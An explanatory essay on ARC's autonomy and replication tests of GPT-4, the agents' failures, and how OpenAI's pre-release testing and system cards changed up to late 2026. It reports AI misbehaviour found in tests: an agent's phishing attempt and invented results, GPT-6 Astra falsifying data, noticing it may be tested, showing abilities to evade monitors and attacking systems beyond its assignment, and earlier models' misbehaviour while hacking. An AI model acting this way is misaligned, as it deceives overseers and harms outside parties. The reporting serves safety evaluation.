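OpenAI was more open about the limits of the test as a whole. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version. The released model had a longer context, so it could take in more text at once, and was better at solving problems in some cases. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements affected some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" of the released model's risky capabilities, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

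Critics said this undercut the result. A model may fail because of a habit that a little more training would remove, such as saying it can't do something it can. Barnes agreed that fine-tuning was "really important" for discovering what a model can do, and described the manual corrections as a substitute for it. She also said her team had not found ways to improve the models much on these tasks.

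Ordinary users could not fine-tune GPT-4 at launch either, which is a reasonable defence of the test as a guide to what those users could do. That defence does not cover someone who steals the weights, or further training by OpenAI. METR (2024) later recommended that evaluators add a safety margin for dangerous capabilities that such training could unlock. ARC's lack of access to the final version is harder to defend, because that was the model the public was about to get.

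### The follow-up paper

The team later tested the released version. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each combining a language model with scaffolding, and had each agent attempt each of 12 tasks once, for 48 runs in total. One agent used Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Humans still supervised the agents and simulated parts of the environment, but no longer helped agents that got stuck.

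The researchers made the tasks easier than replication. An agent that could replicate in the real world should be able to do nearly all of them, so failing most of them is strong evidence that an agent could not replicate, though passing them all would not have proved that it could.

The paper's results table numbers the agents without naming them, but the descriptions of individual runs make it possible to match them up:

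| Agent | Model | Main tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | Released GPT-4 | Server commands | 2: finding a password, making a phone call |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4-early | Server commands, browsing, delegation | 1: finding a password |
| GPT-4-delegate | Released GPT-4 | Server commands, browsing, delegation | 4: finding a password, making a phone call, listing BBC articles, finding a fact on Wikipedia |
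| Claude-assistant | Claude v1.3 | Server commands, browsing, delegation | 2: finding a password, finding a fact on Wikipedia |

The agents succeeded in nine of 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. The BBC result somewhat overstates their ability, because the team had used that task while developing its browsing tool. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in an image and installing a language model on a rented server.

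The agents could often write a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they handled setbacks badly. More than half of one agent's failures ended in a loop of repeated actions. Agents also invented results, such as the names and email addresses of a company's new employees, or blamed invalid login details for errors in their own code. They also understood their own situation poorly. When asked to make sure that its scaffolding would always restart, the Claude agent tried to test its solution with a command that would have shut down the real scaffolding.

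The longest example is a phishing attempt by GPT-4-delegate against a student who had agreed to take part. Over more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name, designed an unconvincing copy of a Harvard login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from being able to replicate themselves. They thought it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could get close, but they did not say the same about the next generation of models.

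The paper also supports the critics on one point, because it shows that the test before release understated what the released model could do. With nearly the same scaffolding, the released GPT-4 completed four tasks and GPT-4-early completed one, a difference that ARC Evals highlighted when it announced the results. The team said fine-tuning might explain the difference. If so, training meant partly to make GPT-4 safer also made it a more capable agent.

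The released version's larger working memory may also explain part of the difference, along with fine-tuning. It could handle about 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, several times as much as the GPT-4-early agent's limit of about 6,000 words. But some of the early agent's failures don't seem to come from a lack of memory. It gave up looking for the phone service's login details after one guess. On the Wikipedia task about the 2022 Austrian presidential election, it didn't scroll far enough and decided to wait for the results. With a single attempt at each task, the size of the difference is uncertain. Both versions failed the same eight harder tasks, so ARC's original verdict was right even though it was based on a weaker model.

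### The risk of the tests themselves

Some readers of the card worried instead that ARC was taking a risk by encouraging a model to replicate. They compared the tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. If GPT-4 had been able to replicate, ARC might have found out too late.

ARC's precautions depended mainly on supervision. In the later study, experimenters approved every action during web browsing and had instructions to stop before an agent dealt with anyone who had not consented. The TaskRabbit test had fallen short of that standard, because the worker did not know that the customer was an AI. Barnes said her team was setting up a safety oversight board and would have to justify experiments to it in advance. She also argued that a test adds little danger if other people are already using the model in similar ways. This argument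 is persuasive for GPT-4, because OpenAI was preparing to release it to the public. It is weaker for a model that no one else has yet connected to the internet or trained for harmful purposes. For such cases, Barnes suggested studying harmless substitutes for the dangerous behaviour.

ARC Evals also reasoned that its agents were too weak to exploit flaws in the setup or hide their actions from a supervisor, and warned that this might change as models improved. Models have since improved a great deal. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 2026 update that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are not tests of replication, but the upper limit of what models can do alone is now difficult to find. METR (2026) could not establish one for Anthropic's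 Claude Mythos 5 when it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June.

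## Testing time before release, and how later OpenAI system cards changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. In its April 2023 post *Our approach to AI safety*, the company wrote that it had spent more than six of those months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned. Critics in 2023 asked why OpenAI had not waited longer, though the period now seems long compared with later reports of testing cut to weeks or days.

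### The 2023 timetable

Much of the testing in those months was on versions that customers never used. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch only four days before release. It had already tested similar versions, so a serious new problem was unlikely, but four days would have left little time to retrain the model if the tests had found one.

OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect racing between developers. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce racing, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI published the forecast in the card without explaining why it had decided against the delay. It gave no figures for the size of the effect and called its forecasting methods experimental, so the forecast is weak evidence that waiting would have reduced racing much.

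Some members of the public were already using GPT-4 before OpenAI's final round of tests on GPT-4-launch. Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023, and confirmed on 14 March that it had been running on a version of GPT-4 customised for search. By the time of those tests, users had reported that the chatbot threatened them or declared its love for them, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges.

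An even earlier trial became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that small tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had not approved them beforehand. OpenAI's card does not mention the trial, so its account of careful preparation omits a case in which the companies' own procedure failed.

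OpenAI's general defence of releasing models early is that laboratory tests can't reveal everything. It argued in the April 2023 post that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, and that companies should release models gradually to more and more people and learn from what happens.

OpenAI tested the image-reading version of GPT-4 with outside users for months before its wider release in September 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a pilot with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for visually impaired people. The pilot began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had grown to 16,000 by September. One tester complained that the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. More than a thousand other early users tried the model over three months, and OpenAI studied samples of their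 requests to see how often people asked it to identify strangers, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs. It then refined its tests and safeguards before the wider release.

Bing shows that this argument depends heavily on how a company releases a model. Microsoft learned from its users and limited the chatbot within days. But those users did not know which model they were testing, and outsiders had no system card to compare with the behaviour they saw.

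### A written threshold for release

In March 2023, OpenAI had not published a rule for what test result would have stopped GPT-4's release. Its Preparedness Framework, first published that December, set a rule for releases. The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing any that still rated critical.

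OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. The new version dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause makes the policy vulnerable to the racing between developers that the forecasters considered in 2023.

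| Model | Release | System card | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day | None |
| GPT-4V | 25 September 2023 | Same day | None |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Medium |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day | Medium |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | None published |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day | Below High |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | High in biology and chemistry |
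| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Same day | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry and in self-improvement |

The ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol received the same ratings except in self-improvement, where it was rated below High.

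GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical rating in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rating prompted OpenAI to slow the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company also encrypted copies of the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules.

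OpenAI's strongest evidence for the rating came from its own experts. They gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In separate tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating was therefore more cautious than Irregular's results alone would have supported.

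Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI publishes a summary of the group's evidence but keeps the full safeguards report private, partly to avoid helping attackers. It set the cut-off scores for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. But the framework improves on 2023, because outsiders can now compare a decision with a rule that OpenAI wrote beforehand.

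### Which version the outsiders tested

ARC never had access to the final version of GPT-4, and later system cards also relied on tests of models other than the one released. For GPT-4V, OpenAI reused GPT-4's assessment in areas such as weapons and self-replication, reasoning that image input "does not meaningfully alter" the model's capabilities there. This is doubtful for self-replication, because ARC's agent had hired a TaskRabbit worker when it could not read a CAPTCHA, and OpenAI warns elsewhere in the GPT-4V card that a model able to solve CAPTCHAs could use systems intended for humans.

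For GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases, starting with unfinished versions and ending with candidates for release. This was a clear improvement on the mostly English-speaking group of 2022.

The o1 card is unusually precise about which version was tested. Outside testers and OpenAI's Preparedness team tested a near-final version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI then made the model better at following instructions and formatting requirements, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That may have been right for o1, but GPT-4's history is a reason for caution, because the released model had outperformed GPT-4-early in follow-up tests by ARC's team.

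Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also told the Financial Times in April 2025 that it was bad practice for a company to release a different model from the one it had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it released.

By 2026, some outside testers had much better access. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-6 Astra, meaning one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. ARC had no such version of the finished GPT-4. A helpful-only version lets testers measure what a model knows without refusals getting in the way, although they still can't train it further themselves.

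SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to test several versions. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The filters blocked all the requests when they were on, but the model's own refusals were still worth restoring because jailbreaks might get around the filters and OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers.

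### How much time they had

The number of outside testers grew after 2023, but some of them had less time to test. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

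Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently received only days to evaluate new models. Some testers of o3, the successor to o1, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had thoroughly tested its models for catastrophic risks.

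Automation can partly make up for short testing periods. Software can try known attacks on each new version overnight. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) to search for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, and it called this safeguard testing more intensive than for any earlier release. But automated searches work best when people already know what to look for. A short test is likely to miss the kind of dangers that took two months to find in GPT-4.

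METR, the successor to ARC's evaluation team, wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple scaffolding, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. For GPT-5, METR had about four weeks before release and could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered a list of METR's questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange for this confidential information, METR had to give up some independence by letting OpenAI's legal and communications teams review and approve its report.

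The total testing effort was also far larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. OpenAI counted more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers. That is several times the most that the 50 experts who tested GPT-4 in 2022 could have worked, given the hours Murgia reported. These totals don't show how long any one group had with a version close to the final model.

The testing of GPT-6 Astra was uneven in the same way. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test it. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output in about half of Apollo's samples included a remark that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

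The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran short of time. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitors, but could not finish testing whether it would do so while carrying out tasks. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. OpenAI included these results in the card alongside its own more favourable ones.

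SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took under three weeks, but its schedule was more workable because OpenAI got the first results early enough to act on them. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) only on 1 December, after both models were out. In its tests, both models had solved an exercise on a simulated company network that contained no deliberately planted way in, with their cyber safeguards disabled.

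### Late and missing cards

A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers and regulators are deciding how far to trust a model. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card 87 days after releasing the model. The delay was partly excusable because much of the card concerns the voice feature, which OpenAI was still testing and had only begun to roll out. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing the tool's card.

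OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". That explanation is reasonable if GPT-4.1 had no new dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and without a card outsiders could not check the tests behind it.

The cards of 2026 came out on time, and OpenAI now records changes to them. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a dated list of corrections, including revised scores for a health test that the company had misconfigured. OpenAI revised the GPT-4 card without such a list. Some critics still want more, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card at length. He complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack many things found in those of its competitor Anthropic.

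A more serious criticism came from David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It matters that the person responsible for explaining OpenAI's safety work to the public had lost confidence in the company, though his remark does not show that any particular card was wrong.

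### Why the cards changed

Critics of the GPT-4 card had asked for broader groups of testers, access to final versions and more safety work before release. OpenAI later made some of these changes, but its cards and framework do not present them as a response to the criticism. In a 2024 paper on external red teaming, the company explains that testers can use early versions to find new capabilities and later ones to check whether the safeguards work. It also recommends giving testers clear instructions, which Labenz had found lacking. The paper gives practical reasons for these choices and does not attribute them to complaints about GPT-4.

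Public commitments probably mattered more. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their most powerful new models and would publish reports on the models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework five months later. The promise may have led to the framework, but the timing alone does not prove it.

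Laws came too late to explain the early changes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to send regulators a report on a powerful model's risks. OpenAI was already publishing most of this information, so these rules may mainly make it harder for the company to stop doing so. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI does not normally disclose how many operations it uses to train a model, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law covers a future model like GPT-4.1.

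The clearest causes of change in OpenAI's account are recent incidents. OpenAI writes that it imposed strict controls on training and testing after the "Hugging Face incident", in which some of its earlier models seriously misbehaved while attempting difficult hacking problems. It also built a new test of whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment when it could not solve a problem legitimately. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

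The most prominent complaint of March 2023 has had little visible effect. The Astra card describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. That is less than the company disclosed about GPT-4's data.
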